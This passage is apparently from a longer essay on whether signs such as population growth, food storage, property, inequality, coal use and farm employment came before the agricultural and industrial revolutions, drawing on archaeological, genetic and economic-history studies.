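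In *An earlier revolution*, Leonardi, Barbujani and Manica (2017) compared present-day farmers and herders with present-day foragers in sub-Saharan Africa, Siberia, and southeast Asia and Oceania. For 64 populations, they measured how often neighbouring genetic variants are inherited together. Chance makes these associations stronger in small populations. The shuffling of DNA in each generation breaks them up, soonest between variants that are far apart. Associations between nearby variants therefore reflect ancient population size, and those between distant variants reflect more recent size. For 24 populations, they also used published estimates based on whole genomes.

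In all three regions, the effective population of food producers' ancestors was at least 10 percent larger than that of foragers' ancestors. The difference was present 20,000 years ago in nearly every comparison, and it widened in Africa and southeast Asia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Leonardi and colleagues think cultural differences among ice-age foragers, such as how settled or well connected they were, may have made some groups more likely to take up farming.

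Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2011), in *Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time*, also found growth before farming. They analysed 367 complete sequences of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Of 15 lineages that had branched rapidly, 13 began to do so more than 10,000 years ago. From the Chinese samples, they estimated that the population grew about thirtyfold between 13,000 and 4,000 years ago. The earliest domesticated crops they accept in the region, two kinds of millet at Dadiwan in northern China, are 7,900 years old, so the growth began about 5,000 years earlier. The gap would be about half that if cultivation began 10,400 years ago, as some archaeologists think. Thirtyfold growth over 9,000 years averages 0.04 percent a year, the same slow rate as in Wyoming and Colorado.

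Both studies support the view that populations were growing before farming, but neither dates the growth well enough to give a reliable lead time:

- The comparison by Leonardi and colleagues begins 20,000 years ago, when the difference mostly already existed, so it can't reveal when the difference arose. Their dates also assume a generation of 25 years. A generation of 30 years would move a change from 12,000 to 14,400 years ago.
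- Today's foragers may descend from larger groups that later shrank or broke up. Their genomes could then look as if their ancestors had always been few. Leonardi and colleagues consider this less likely, because their two methods agree, but they cannot exclude it.
- Many of the individual estimates fall between 10,000 and 4,000 years ago, when archaeological evidence suggests that farming populations were growing. Effective size is evidently a poor guide to headcount in that period.
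- The dates for individual lineages are very loose. One method used by Zheng and colleagues puts the expansion of a particular lineage about 13,000 years ago, with a range from 9,350 to 16,800. Another puts it at 17,700.

### Where farming came from outside

In regions that imported farming, population tended to rise with it or soon afterwards. In *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023) used 5,263 radiocarbon dates from 1,330 sites to produce a population curve for Italy and the surrounding islands. The curve stays low until about 8,100 years ago, when the first farmers settled on the southeastern coast, and then climbs to a peak 7,500 years ago, by which time farming was established across the region. It then declines for about a thousand years, a boom and bust that a long-run average would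 hide.

The lag was short on the Japanese island of Kyushu. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (the Kyushu study) dates a marked change in the population growth rate to about 100 years after the earliest evidence of rice farming.

Both cases suggest that farming could raise population quickly when a tested set of crops and methods arrived all at once. Where people developed farming themselves over two or three thousand years, any effect on population should have been more gradual. Neither case helps establish whether crowding led people to invent farming, because it had been invented elsewhere.

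### Settled life and stored grain in southwest Asia

Southwest Asia is the best place to look for signs other than population, because archaeologists have found houses, stores and tools there from well before farming. People were settling down very early. At Ohalo II, the camp from 23,000 years ago where people may have grown cereals on a small scale, the remains of migratory birds and the ripening seasons of the plants indicate that people were there all year. Bones of house mice, which live off human settlements, support this.

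Bar-Yosef (2001), in *From Sedentary Foragers to Village Hierarchies*, argues that foragers settled year-round and became mobile again more than once, as conditions allowed. He mentions ice-age camps at Kostenki and Avdeevo in Russia, where people built huts with mammoth bones and seem to have stayed through the year. On this view, settlement was reversible until people combined it with cultivation.

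The next important settlements belong to the Natufian culture, which began in the Levant around 12,500 BC. Bar-Yosef's *The Natufian Culture in the Levant, Threshold to the Origins of Agriculture* describes hamlets of round, partly sunken houses three to six metres across, with stone foundations and probably roofs of brush and wood. People rebuilt the houses repeatedly, so they must have left and come back. Storage was rare. The few examples include a paved bin at one site and plastered pits at another, although baskets would have left no trace. In the later Natufian, from about 10,800 BC, many groups became more mobile again.

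The first large food stores date from around 9500 BC. *Demography and Storage Systems During the Southern Levantine Neolithic Demographic Transition* (Kuijt 2008) describes silos at Dhra', in what is now Jordan. Their builders stood notched stones upright, many of them old grinding stones, and laid wooden beams across them to raise the floor, which kept the contents dry and ventilated. Netiv Hagdud probably had a similar building, three metres square. The silos held wild plants, mainly cereals, and no Natufian storage on this scale is known.

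Storage was a leading sign of domestication but perhaps only a coincident sign of cultivation. The silos were built about 1,000 years before the domesticated wheat at Nevalı Çori and 1,500 years before cultivation was common. But they are slightly later than 9700 BC, the earliest plausible start of sustained cultivation, and Kuijt acknowledges that the people who built them may have been cultivating some of their wild cereals.

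Kuijt considers storage more important than domestication. In the Levant, seeds ripen mainly from April to June and fruit from September to November, so stored food let people stay in one place between harvests. Less travel and a steadier diet would have reduced the strain on women and increased births. This is plausible, and by the arithmetic above, a very small increase in births would have been enough to double the growth rate. But Kuijt has little direct evidence for this mechanism, and the main growth in settlement size came long after the first silos.

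| Period in the southern Levant | Approximate dates | Area of the largest settlements | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Natufian | 10,800–9700 BC | 0.2 hectares | Little evidence |
| Pre-Pottery Neolithic A | 9700–8500 BC | About 1 hectare | Separate silos for wild plants |
| Middle Pre-Pottery Neolithic B | 8500–7300 BC | 2.5 to 5 hectares | Bins inside and outside houses |
| Late Pre-Pottery Neolithic B | 7300–6700 BC | 10 to 14 hectares | Rooms set aside for storage |

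Kuijt dates the main period of growth to about 1,200 years after domesticated plants appeared, when villages such as Basta and 'Ain Ghazal expanded to 10 hectares or more. A 10-hectare village would have had 900 inhabitants at 90 people per hectare, or nearly 3,000 at 294 per hectare, the highest density Kuijt mentions from studies of modern villages. The comparison over time is more informative than either estimate.

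Even the late rise may not reflect faster population growth. People may have moved into fewer, larger villages for protection, labour or ritual, while the region's total population stayed much the same. Kuijt favours this explanation for at least part of the increase, because the number of burials did not rise with village size. The same could be true of the earlier, fivefold increase from Natufian hamlets to the villages with silos. Settlement size is therefore weak evidence that population growth came either before or after the transition, though it does show that large villages were a consequence of farming rather than a warning of it. By the time of these large villages, storage had moved indoors, which may have restricted who could use it and so is relevant to the origins of property.

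### Food per hectare and the tools to get it

In an economy without fuel-burning machines, the closest equivalent of energy use is the food energy people obtain from each hectare of land, which can be estimated only very roughly for this period. Bar-Yosef puts the best territory size for a band of foragers in the Mediterranean woodland at 300 to 500 square kilometres. If a band had 25 members who each ate 900,000 kilocalories a year, it took about 450 to 750 kilocalories a year from each hectare, the energy in 140 to 230 grams of grain. A sown hectare that yielded even 100 kilograms of grain beyond the seed would have supplied several hundred times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference because foragers never used most of their territory, but sown land clearly supplied more food per hectare.

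Food per hectare could rise without a rise in food per hour of work. In the behavioural ecology that Weitzel and Codding use, foragers who run short of game turn to seeds and other plants that are abundant but laborious to gather and prepare. The land then feeds more people, but each of them works harder for a meal. A rise in food per hectare could therefore have begun while living standards were falling, and anyone looking for rising prosperity as a sign of the transition would have missed it.

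Plant remains give some idea of when diets shifted. People at Ohalo II already ate a wide range of seeds, but cereals made up only a small part of the wild grasses there. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* also reports a small share of cereals at the Natufian site of Wadi al-Hammeh 27 and at Körtik Tepe in southeastern Turkey. Cereals first dominate the grains at Qaramel in northern Syria, around 9700 BC. At Mureybet, also in Syria, their share had risen by then, but other grasses still made up the majority. The shift towards cereals, the most relevant change for later yields, happened at roughly the same time as the earliest sustained cultivation and more than a thousand years before domesticated wheat.

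Tools changed much earlier. Stone mortars and bowls for preparing plants first appeared in the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, and archaeologists recovered wild cereal starch from a grinding slab at Ohalo II. Natufian people had sickles, mortars and pestles. *Cereal processing at Early Neolithic Göbekli Tepe, southeastern Turkey* describes a specialised set of pounding and grinding tools that people developed over a long period before they grew domesticated cereals on a large scale. Husking and grinding make grain easier to digest, quicker to cook and richer in usable energy, so these tools raised the value of a harvest before anyone improved the plants.

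Grinding tools appear at Ohalo II more than eleven thousand years before farming, which is too early to be of much use to a forecaster. They look more like a precondition for farming than a sign that it was near. The number of tools at each site, or the share designed for cereals, might give a better-timed signal than their first appearance.

### Climate as a common cause

Climate could have produced many of these changes at once. Rainfall in the Levant was increasing before the first Natufian hamlets appeared and peaked during the Natufian period. It fell during the Younger Dryas, a cold, dry spell from roughly 10,800 to 9700 BC, and recovered around the start of the Holocene, the present warm period. More rain meant more wild cereals and game, which would have let people settle, store food and have more children without any of these changes causing the others.

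Archaeologists disagree about whether good or bad conditions prompted cultivation. Bar-Yosef closely links the worsening climate to the first cultivation by settled foragers, who could no longer rely on wild stands. The dates don't fit this view well. Late Natufian groups became more mobile during the dry spell known as the Younger Dryas, and the firmer evidence for sustained cultivation comes after it ended. Small-scale cultivation during the dry spell may have left no trace, but on present evidence the improvement in climate seems more likely to have been the trigger.

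Evidence from other regions suggests a broad influence on population growth that varied in strength. Zahid and colleagues argue that forager and farmer populations on different continents would be very unlikely to grow at the same rate, as they did, unless something common to all of them, such as global climate or human biology, regulated their numbers. Leonardi and colleagues tested the role of regional climate by reconstructing how much plant growth it supported. In Siberia, the ancestors of food producers lived in areas where the climate became more favourable, which explains much of the widening population gap between them and foragers. Climate did not explain the gap in Africa or southeast Asia, but the reconstructions were too coarse to show small favourable areas such as river valleys or springs.

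Climate also cannot explain the timing everywhere. People in eastern North America domesticated squash more than six thousand years after the Holocene began. Even there, climate may have contributed indirectly. Weitzel and Codding cite a study of Tennessee by Miller, who argues that warmth first made deer, nuts and shellfish more plentiful, which allowed the population to grow. In Miller's account, climate later caused these foods to decline, leaving a dense population dependent on small seeds.

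If climate was a common cause of these signs, together they are weaker evidence than they appear. An observer in the Levant around 12,000 BC might have counted hamlets, sickles and a growing population as three separate signs of a coming transition, when all three could have been effects of the same rise in rainfall. Sustained cultivation was still more than two thousand years away, and the dry spell that followed the wetter period reversed much of the move to settled life.

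## Property and inequality around the start of farming

A forager can eat what she gathers the same day, but a farmer works for months before the harvest and must keep part of it as seed. Farming is therefore worth the effort only if other people leave the crop alone. The economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi argue that private property had to exist before anyone had a good reason to farm, which would make it a leading sign. Inequality could also have come before farming, if powerful people forced others to settle and farm, or after it, once families had fields and herds to pass on.

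### Why farming might have needed property

*The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi, 2019) starts from the claim that early farming yielded less per hour of work than foraging. In earlier research, Bowles compared 15 cereal crops, grown without draught animals as the first farmers grew them, with the wild foods of five foraging populations. On average, the crops returned 63 percent as many calories per hour of work. Allowing for the long wait before harvest lowers this to 58 percent.

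These figures come mostly from the past century, not from the time of the first farmers. This probably biases the comparison in favour of farming, because farmers had already pushed these foragers onto poorer land. The use of averages is a more serious problem. Bowles and Choi accept that a few hours on the best plot may have yielded more than the same time spent collecting the least rewarding wild food. Their evidence is therefore stronger against a wholesale switch to farming than against small-scale cultivation, which probably came first.

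Farming used much less land than foraging. A hectare of early Neolithic wheat in Europe could supply more than two-thirds of the calories that a family of five needed, while foragers used about 60 square kilometres for the same number of people. But with perhaps five million people on Earth, land was plentiful and labour was scarce, so saving land was a weak reason to farm. Bowles and Choi think the small area mattered because a family could mark out and defend a field, a grain store or a herd much more easily than game and wild plants scattered over 60 square kilometres.

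Their remaining premise is that foragers' sharing rules removed the reward for farming. Among the Batek, foragers in Malaysia, two men once planted some rice. Other members of the group harvested it, and the two men felt obliged to share the crop with everyone, so they gave up farming.

### The model

Bowles and Choi turned this argument into a game in which people meet in pairs and settle who gets the food each has produced. Players they call Civics share equally and fight anyone known for refusing to share. Bourgeois players keep what they produce and usually respect other people's possessions, but they contest a possession with probability μ, which is higher when it is unclear who owns what. If v is the value of the food and c is the cost of losing a fight (with c larger than v), claiming possession pays better than sharing once the Bourgeois fraction of the group exceeds

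b* = [v(1 − μ) + c(1 + μ)] / 2c

Suppose losing a fight sets a player back by twice the value of the food. If players contest one possession in ten, the threshold for establishing a property system is 77.5 percent of the group. If they contest nine in ten, it is 97.5 percent. Clearer ownership makes a property system easier to establish, but the threshold is always above half, so a lone person who claims property just gets into fights.

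In the model, groups cross this threshold by chance. People occasionally try a strategy that doesn't benefit them, and rarely, enough of them do so at once. If each person in a group of ten had a one-in-five chance of claiming possession in any period, at least eight would do so together about once every 13,000 periods. In a group of a hundred, at least eighty would practically never do so together. Bowles and Choi acknowledge this difficulty for the larger villages of southwest Asia, and suggest that people there may have agreed on new rules through discussion.

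Each player also chooses between foraging and farming. Among Civics, a farmer shares the harvest but supplies all the seed, so farming must outproduce foraging by more than the value of the seed. Among Bourgeois players, farming can be worthwhile even if it produces less, provided that crops cause fewer disputes. For example, suppose that farming yields 63 percent as much as foraging after setting aside seed, that the seed is worth a third of this yield, and that losing a fight does harm equal to twice a forager's product. If people contest 90 percent of claims to wild food, farming is worthwhile only if they contest fewer than about 69 percent of claims to crops.

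The model allows four paths away from foraging and sharing, only two of which lead to lasting farming.

| Path | What happens to property | What happens to farming | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False start | Too few people claim it, and sharing returns | People try it and give up | Ohalo II, the Batek |
| Property first | Spreads among foragers | Follows later | Abu Hureyra in Syria |
| Property only | Spreads among foragers | Never becomes worthwhile | Native Californians |
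| Property, then both | Starts on a small scale | Each helps the other to spread | Some of the independent origins of farming |

Bowles and Choi published an earlier version, a computer simulation, in *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013). It also included competition between groups, changes in climate, and Sharers, who give up their food to anyone who claims it. According to the blog post *Agriculture and property* (2013), which quotes the paper, farming with private property emerged in only 31 of 1,000 simulated metapopulations (sets of interacting groups). When it did emerge, the process was slow and sometimes halting.

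A success rate of 3 percent fits the historical pattern, since farming arose independently perhaps a dozen times among tens of thousands of groups. But the rate depends on the model's settings, and many other explanations could also account for farming's rarity. In a replication on CoMSES Net, a repository of computer models, farming-friendly property rights were among the most important settings, along with group size, group structure and how conservative people were. Farming could emerge in the replication even when it was no more productive than foraging. This makes the argument more credible as an account of how farming could have begun, but it isn't evidence that farming did begin that way. Bowles called the argument an informed theory, according to KUNC's *Why humans took up farming* (2013).

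### A rival explanation from population density

*Spread of the cycles* also accepts that early farming often returned fewer calories for the effort than foraging, but describes an explanation for its adoption that doesn't depend on property. As more foragers share a territory, each extra hour of foraging brings in less food. Farmers with plenty of land to clear don't face this problem at first. Above some population density, combining foraging with a little farming therefore yields more food for the same effort than foraging alone, and people can go back to only foraging if density falls.

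Bowles and Choi object that many groups would then have farmed a little, whereas societies tend to rely on farming either heavily or hardly at all. In a sample of 870 small-scale societies, mostly from the mid-twentieth century, 23 percent got at most 15 percent of their food from farming and herding, and another 23 percent got at least 85 percent. Only 21 percent got between 35 and 65 percent. The tendency is real but moderate, since an even spread would put 15 percent of societies at each extreme and 30 percent in the middle range. It also reflects thousands of years in which farmers displaced foragers. Bowles and Choi's 2013 paper describes long periods of mixed farming and foraging as the norm, and they concede that their later model is poorly suited to such slow transitions.

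The argument is stronger for Australia, where people foraged until the late eighteenth century although much of the land suited crops that were important elsewhere. Australians borrowed technologies from farmers in the region and gathered wild plants that people in Melanesia cultivated. Ignorance and unsuitable land are therefore poor explanations for why they did not farm. Low population density could still be part of the explanation.

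Bowles and Choi also cite cemetery evidence that population was stable or falling for almost 800 years before the first farming in the Levant, and for longer in North America. The North American claim conflicts with Weitzel and Codding's finding that the number of radiocarbon dates rose before squash was first domesticated. Neither method is good enough to rule out population density as a cause.

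### Physical traces of property

Ownership can leave no trace, so archaeologists look for possessions worth defending and signs of who controlled them. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origin of Private Property*, a set of slides by Bowles and Choi (2018), lists private storage, houses and fishing gear. Its examples include the food stores of mammoth hunters on the Russian Plain about 20,000 years ago and the settled fishing community of Huaca Prieta in Peru from about 13,000 years ago.

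At Huaca Prieta, people fished with nets and floats and later took up crops and irrigation. Bowles and Choi think individuals or families probably owned the fishing gear and then extended the same rules to fields and trees. The sequence is plausible, but they infer private ownership from the value of the gear, and a net could have belonged to everyone who helped make it.

Where people stored their food is better evidence, because a family can control a bin inside its house more easily than a separate silo. In the southern Levant, storage moved from separate silos to bins in and around houses only after 8500 BC. These signs of household control appear after the earliest plausible date for sustained cultivation and around the time of the first domesticated wheat. This timing fits the view that property developed gradually alongside farming better than the view that property came first.

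The clearest case is later still, at Çatalhöyük, a town of tightly packed houses in central Turkey from the early and middle seventh millennium BC. Twiss, Bogaard and colleagues (2024) report in *But some were more equal than others* that staple foods were stored inside the houses, and conclude that each household presumably controlled its own supply. Bowles and Choi point out that people there kept farmed food in private stores but displayed their hunting successes in more public spaces, which suggests different rules for crops and game. Indoor storage is imperfect evidence of private property, however, because a household may have had to feed any neighbour who asked.

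Bowles and Choi have changed their view of whether farming or private property came first. In 2002, they thought farming led to private property. In 2013, they argued that the two evolved together, and the Santa Fe Institute (2013), where Bowles works, announced that neither could have driven the other by itself. By 2019, they thought property probably came first, which is the only one of the three views that would make property a clear leading sign of farming.

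Property may have preceded farming in some places, but nobody has reliably estimated by how long, and in southwest Asia the better evidence indicates that the two appeared at roughly the same time. Treating property as a sign of coming farming would also have produced false alarms. Before European contact, Native Californians owned food stores, ocean-going boats and bead money without taking up farming. If Bowles and Choi are right that property was a precondition for farming, finding it in a foraging society would reveal little about whether farming was near.

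### Measuring inequality from house floors

Inequality is easier to date because many excavated settlements have enough houses to compare. Researchers measure the floor area of each house and calculate a Gini coefficient for the settlement. Suppose a village has five houses with floors of 20, 30, 30, 40 and 80 square metres. The ten possible pairs of houses differ by a total of 260 square metres. Dividing this by the square of the number of houses (25) times the average floor area (40) gives

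260 / (25 × 40) = 0.26

With only five houses, the coefficient can't exceed 0.8, even if one house has all the space. A common correction multiplies it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of houses, which raises it from 0.26 to 0.325. The result is also sensitive to missing houses. Without the largest one, the uncorrected coefficient falls to 0.125.

A large house may belong to a rich family, or just to one with many children or with animals indoors. Kohler, Green and Ortman (2026), in *Kuznets at -7000*, argue that this ambiguity matters less than it seems, because children, allies and ritual duties were forms of wealth in small societies. Comparing houses within one settlement also removes most differences due to climate and building methods. This is a reasonable defence, although counting children, allies and ritual duties as wealth makes the term very broad.

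House sizes probably understate inequality. They also miss differences between settlements, and two villages with quite different distributions of house size can have the same Gini coefficient. Other measures can give very different results. In the Carpathian Basin, a large plain in central Europe, Gini coefficients average over 0.7 for grave goods but about 0.2 for houses. The two measure different things, since people may show off at a funeral, and goods left in a grave can't be inherited as a house can.

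### Inequality after cultivation became common

In 2025, Kohler and colleagues published the largest study of house sizes, covering 47,019 residential units at 1,173 sites. They ranked each settlement by its position in the local hierarchy, from isolated hamlets to capital cities, and by the number of levels in that hierarchy. They also scored how much production depended on scarce land, from economies limited only by labour to those with extensive terraces, irrigation or drainage.

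Lasting inequality typically appeared more than a thousand years after cultivation became common. In the smallest independent settlements, the average inequality coefficient stayed slightly below 0.25 before and after farming began. Almost all of the increase was in settlements that belonged to a hierarchy. Small differences appeared there when farming began, then grew steadily in the highest-ranked settlements, and faster after about 4,500 years.

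Scarce land and settlement hierarchies were among the best predictors of inequality. Kohler and colleagues think population growth made good land scarce and drew villages into larger political units, where some households could gain more than others and pass on their advantages. The worldwide trend in inequality may partly reflect which regions have data for each period. But inequality stayed flat in the smallest settlements, which is good evidence that farming alone did not make people unequal.

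Kerig and colleagues used the same database to compare the 2,000 years before cultivation became common with the 2,000 years after. The median coefficients in most regions were between 0.2 and 0.3. For every region, the range with a 90 percent probability of containing the true change included zero, so no region had a clear change.

An estimated range that includes zero is good evidence of little change only if the range is narrow. The range for the Andes is wide because the sample is small, so inequality there might have risen a lot, fallen a lot or stayed the same. The range for western Asia and Cyprus is narrower, which is fairly good evidence that inequality barely changed there. This region also has the best evidence on the origins of farming.

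Kerig and colleagues found a weak worldwide tendency for inequality to rise after cultivation became common. This is compatible with the delayed rise in the larger study, because they averaged over the whole 2,000 years and over settlements of every rank, which would make a late rise confined to the top settlements hard to see. But the two studies share data and several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

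Kohler, Green and Ortman extended the analysis to 50,170 structures at 1,272 sites and added average house size as a proxy for living standards. In the worldwide data, house size tends to rise before inequality does. They caution that this order needs checking region by region. Larger houses could also mean larger households. If the order holds, growing prosperity was an early sign of inequality, though not of farming.

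Evidence from the Carpathian Basin suggests that inequality was not bound to rise after farming began. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* (Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues, 2025) covers settlements from the arrival of farming around 6000 BC to about 1000 BC. House-size coefficients averaged 0.209, with no significant difference between the early and late parts of the period. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people limited inequality by leaving large settlements, burying valuables with the dead and using spare labour to dig communal ditches.

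The result for the late period is less certain than the study's length suggests, because only 11 of the settlements with a house-size coefficient date from the Bronze Age and hardly any houses survive from between 3800 and 2000 BC. The study could have missed a modest late rise in inequality. Even so, the evidence counts against a steady increase that began with farming.

At Çatalhöyük, Twiss and colleagues compared houses by their food, tools, ornaments and burials as well as their size. These measures did not rise or fall together. Households had similar access to staple foods. Income inequality seems to have been higher in the middle of the town's history, but this did not last. Bowles and Fochesato's survey of western Eurasia, *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* (2024), reaches a similar conclusion. It dates enduring inequality to at least four thousand years after farming began.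 By then, new farming methods had made land and other material wealth more valuable relative to labour, and early states had concentrated power.

Estimates of the delay range from one thousand to more than four thousand years, partly because researchers set different standards for how large and lasting a difference must be. On any of these estimates, inequality was a lagging sign of farming. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson made the main argument for the opposite order when they proposed that elites forced foragers to settle and farm. Bowles and Choi reply that the first states in southwest Asia came about six thousand years after the first domesticated crops, and that Abu Hureyra, one of the best-studied early farming villages, has no sign of a ruling group or of rising inequality. Researchers can't use house sizes to test the proposal in Europe because the sample has almost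 no settlements there from before farming.

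## Coal, land and jobs before the Industrial Revolution

Historians can estimate energy use and men's occupations in England for about two centuries before 1760, the traditional start of the Industrial Revolution. By the first decade of the eighteenth century, coal already supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales, and nearly half of English men worked outside farming. But coal use grew unusually slowly in the half-century before 1760, so these changes did not lead smoothly into the Industrial Revolution.

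### Economies that ran on plants

The historian E. A. Wrigley, in *The Path to Sustained Growth*, describes all economies before the Industrial Revolution as "organic" because they got almost all their energy from growing plants. People burned wood for heat, crops fed the workers, and hay and oats fed the horses and oxen. Wind and water supplied little power by comparison. Most raw materials, such as wool, leather and timber, also came from the land, and smelting iron took large amounts of charcoal, which was made from wood. Fuel, food and transport therefore competed for the same land.

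Wrigley estimates that the sunlight reaching England and Wales in a year carries as much energy as 16 billion tons of coal, of which plants could have captured only the equivalent of about 56 million tons. The real limit was much lower, because some land was too steep, high or thin-soiled to farm and part of the ploughland lay fallow each year. By the 1850s, people in England and Wales were burning roughly 60 million tons of coal a year, which gave them about as much energy as plants covering the whole country could have captured.

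Muscle power was even scarcer than the food supply suggests, because a man needs at least 1,500 kilocalories a day to stay alive. If he eats 2,500, he has at most 1,000 left for work, and if he eats 3,500, he has at most 2,000. A 40 percent increase in food therefore doubles the work he can do, and a poor harvest cuts his work proportionally more than his food.

Organic economies were Malthusian because they depended on land, so growth tended to undermine itself. Coal offered a way out because its supply didn't depend on that year's plant growth. In *The organic economy*, the historian Paul Warde contrasts the annual flow of energy through plants with the stock of energy in coal, which built up over millions of years and which people can use as fast as miners dig it out.

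### A rising share and a slowing growth rate

A VoxEU summary of Wrigley's research gives energy use in England and Wales for one decade in each half-century. The totals include food for people, fodder for draught animals, firewood, wind, water and coal. The shares and growth rates below are calculated from those figures. A petajoule is roughly the food energy that 250,000 well-fed adults consume in a year.

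| Decade | Coal (petajoules a year) | All energy (petajoules a year) | Coal's share | Annual growth of coal since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 6.9 | 65.1 | 11% | – |
| 1600–09 | 14.5 | 78.1 | 19% | 1.9% |
| 1650–59 | 39.1 | 116.8 | 33% | 2.0% |
| 1700–09 | 84.0 | 168.9 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 1750–59 | 140.8 | 230.9 | 61% | 1.0% |
| 1800–09 | 408.7 | 517.1 | 79% | 2.2% |
| 1850–59 | 1,689.1 | 1,835.3 | 92% | 2.9% |

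Coal's share rose in every interval. It reached a third about a century before 1760 and a half about 55 years before it. These lead times are 50 years longer if measured from 1810, when productivity growth may have sped up. The share was much less useful as a sign of the earlier turning point around 1600, by which time it had risen only from 11 to 19 percent.

Between the 1700s and the 1750s, coal use rose by a factor of 1.68, or 1.0 percent a year, the slowest pace in the table and half the rate of a century earlier. Extrapolating from this slowdown would have misled a forecaster in the 1750s, because the growth rate then more than doubled.

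The share was the better guide partly because a given rate of growth matters more when the share is larger. In the first half of the seventeenth century, coal use grew by 2.0 percent a year from a small base, and the extra coal raised total energy use by 31 percent. In the first half of the eighteenth century, coal use grew half as fast, but the extra coal raised total energy use by 34 percent.

The slowdown also has a fairly ordinary explanation: coal had nearly finished replacing firewood, and its later uses had hardly begun. Assuming the two fuels supplied nearly all the heat, coal's share rose from 40 percent in the 1600s to 79 percent in the 1700s and 86 percent in the 1750s. Population growth had also slowed, judging by food consumption, which rose by 36 percent in the first half of the seventeenth century but by only 9 percent in the first half of the eighteenth.

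The shares are less certain than the table suggests, mainly because few people recorded how much wood they burned. On Wrigley's figures, coal overtook firewood in about the 1620s. *The rise of coal* (Warde, 2025) puts this in the 1660s and 1670s, and estimates that people used two and a half times as much coal as wood by 1760, whereas Wrigley's figures imply about six times. With Warde's ratio, coal's share in the 1750s would be about 53 percent instead of 61. That would shift the dates by some decades, but coal's long rise is not in doubt. The more serious problem for a forecaster is that nobody in 1700 had a reason to treat 50 percent as a meaningful threshold.

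### Why people burned coal, and what they couldn't do with it

Warde estimates that England's supply of firewood grew by about 0.1 percent a year until the middle of the eighteenth century. He rejects, as historians have for some time, the old explanation that coal use rose because the country ran out of trees. People cleared woods mostly because farmland earned more rent.

Coal was cheaper than wood for anyone who lived near a mine or a waterway. A miner could produce more fuel per hour than a woodcutter and could work for most of the year. Firewood took months to dry, and a wagonload of it was partly air and water. Between the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, wood prices in London rose faster than coal prices. By the later seventeenth century, most places with good transport from a coalfield had switched to coal, while people elsewhere kept burning wood until canals reached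 them. After that, coal use grew mainly because population and industry grew faster in the regions that already used it.

For most of this period, coal supplied heat but not motion. It easily replaced wood under a salt pan or a dye vat, where a barrier kept the smoke away from the product. Brewers and lime burners used it too. Smelting iron with coal was harder because impurities spoiled the metal, and solving this problem took many decades of trial and error. Ploughing, weaving and hauling still depended mostly on muscle. An economy that got half its energy from coal in 1700 therefore still faced the organic limit on nearly all its mechanical work.

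The steam engine removed that limit slowly. For a long time it only drove pumps, mostly in mines. After 1780, engineers used it to turn wheels, which made it suitable for factories and later for locomotives. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* gives an estimate, from the energy scholar Vaclav Smil's sources, that steam engines still burned only about a tenth of England's coal by 1800. Wrigley considers the Industrial Revolution complete only in the mid-nineteenth century, when steam had become the main source of mechanical power for industry and railways had replaced much of the animal muscle in land transport.

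The distinction helps explain why coal's share rose so early without an immediate jump in growth. It also suggests that a forecaster should have asked what coal could not yet do. Progress on turning heat into motion was arguably a more specific sign than the amount of coal burned, though it would have given much less warning.

### The move out of farm work

Farm employment began to fall at about the same time productivity began to grow. Wallis, Colson and Chilosi (2018), in *Structural change and economic growth in the British economy*, traced men's occupations through wills and related probate records, which often state what the dead man did for a living. They used nearly 415,000 records from 23 English counties and 44,000 from Wales. As a check, they collected the occupations of 231,552 fathers whose sons became apprentices in London.

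To correct the raw count of farmers in these records, Wallis and colleagues weighted the counties by population and added London, which their probate sample omitted and where hardly anyone farmed. They also treated records from 1620 as evidence about 1600, because men in the probate records died at 53 on average, while the average worker was 39.

The hardest bias to correct was that wealthier people were more likely to leave probate records. If 5 percent of deaths produced a record, the sample would include many of the country's merchants but few of its small farmers. Raising coverage to 50 percent would add a few more merchants and many more farmers. Wallis and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing counties and decades with different coverage. Each extra percentage point of coverage raised farming's share by about 0.1 points. In Herefordshire in the 1650s, where the records covered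 about 10 percent of deaths, they therefore added nearly 9 points to the farming share to estimate its level at full coverage.

After these corrections, farming employed 68 percent of English men in the first two decades of the seventeenth century, 62 percent in the 1640s and 1650s, 53 percent by the end of the century and 48 percent in the 1720s and 1730s. The decline began around 1600, about 160 years before 1760 but at roughly the same time as productivity growth.

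Gregory Clark and two co-authors had used many of the same wills to argue that farming's share stayed near 60 percent from the 1560s to the 1650s. Wallis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the adjustments for age and for London, whose population grew from about 80,000 in 1550 to 400,000 in 1650, and to an early sample that came mostly from southern England and from a period of poor record-keeping.

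The evidence for a real decline is strong. Wallis and colleagues have records for 30 to 40 percent of the men who died in the seventeenth century. Farming's overall share could have stayed constant only if it rose from 63 to 75 percent among the men without records while it fell among the men with them. Wales is a useful comparison because the same kinds of records show little change there, with farming's share at roughly 80 percent in 1600 and 77 percent a century later. Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine reports that a much larger Cambridge project, with over 160 million census, parish and probate records, also found a steep fall in farm work in the seventeenth century.

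It is unclear whether farming's share kept falling after about 1730. It stops falling in the corrected series, but by then the sample represents the country less well, and Broadberry and his co-authors estimate that the decline continued. Wallis and colleagues combined their shares with Broadberry's output figures and found that output per worker in industry grew by 0.90 percent a year between the 1630s and the 1700s, about as fast as during the Industrial Revolution. Growth in output per worker then slowed in farming, industry and services, so the slowdown in coal use was not the only discouraging sign in the decades before 1760.

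### Towns

England was an unlikely place for early urban growth. Campop (2024), the blog of a Cambridge research group on population history, describes Britain in 1600 as sparsely populated, rural and on the economic fringes of Europe. Paris had perhaps 245,000 people and Naples 225,000. In the Dutch Republic, perhaps 30 percent of people lived in towns of at least 2,500, rising to 40 percent by 1700.

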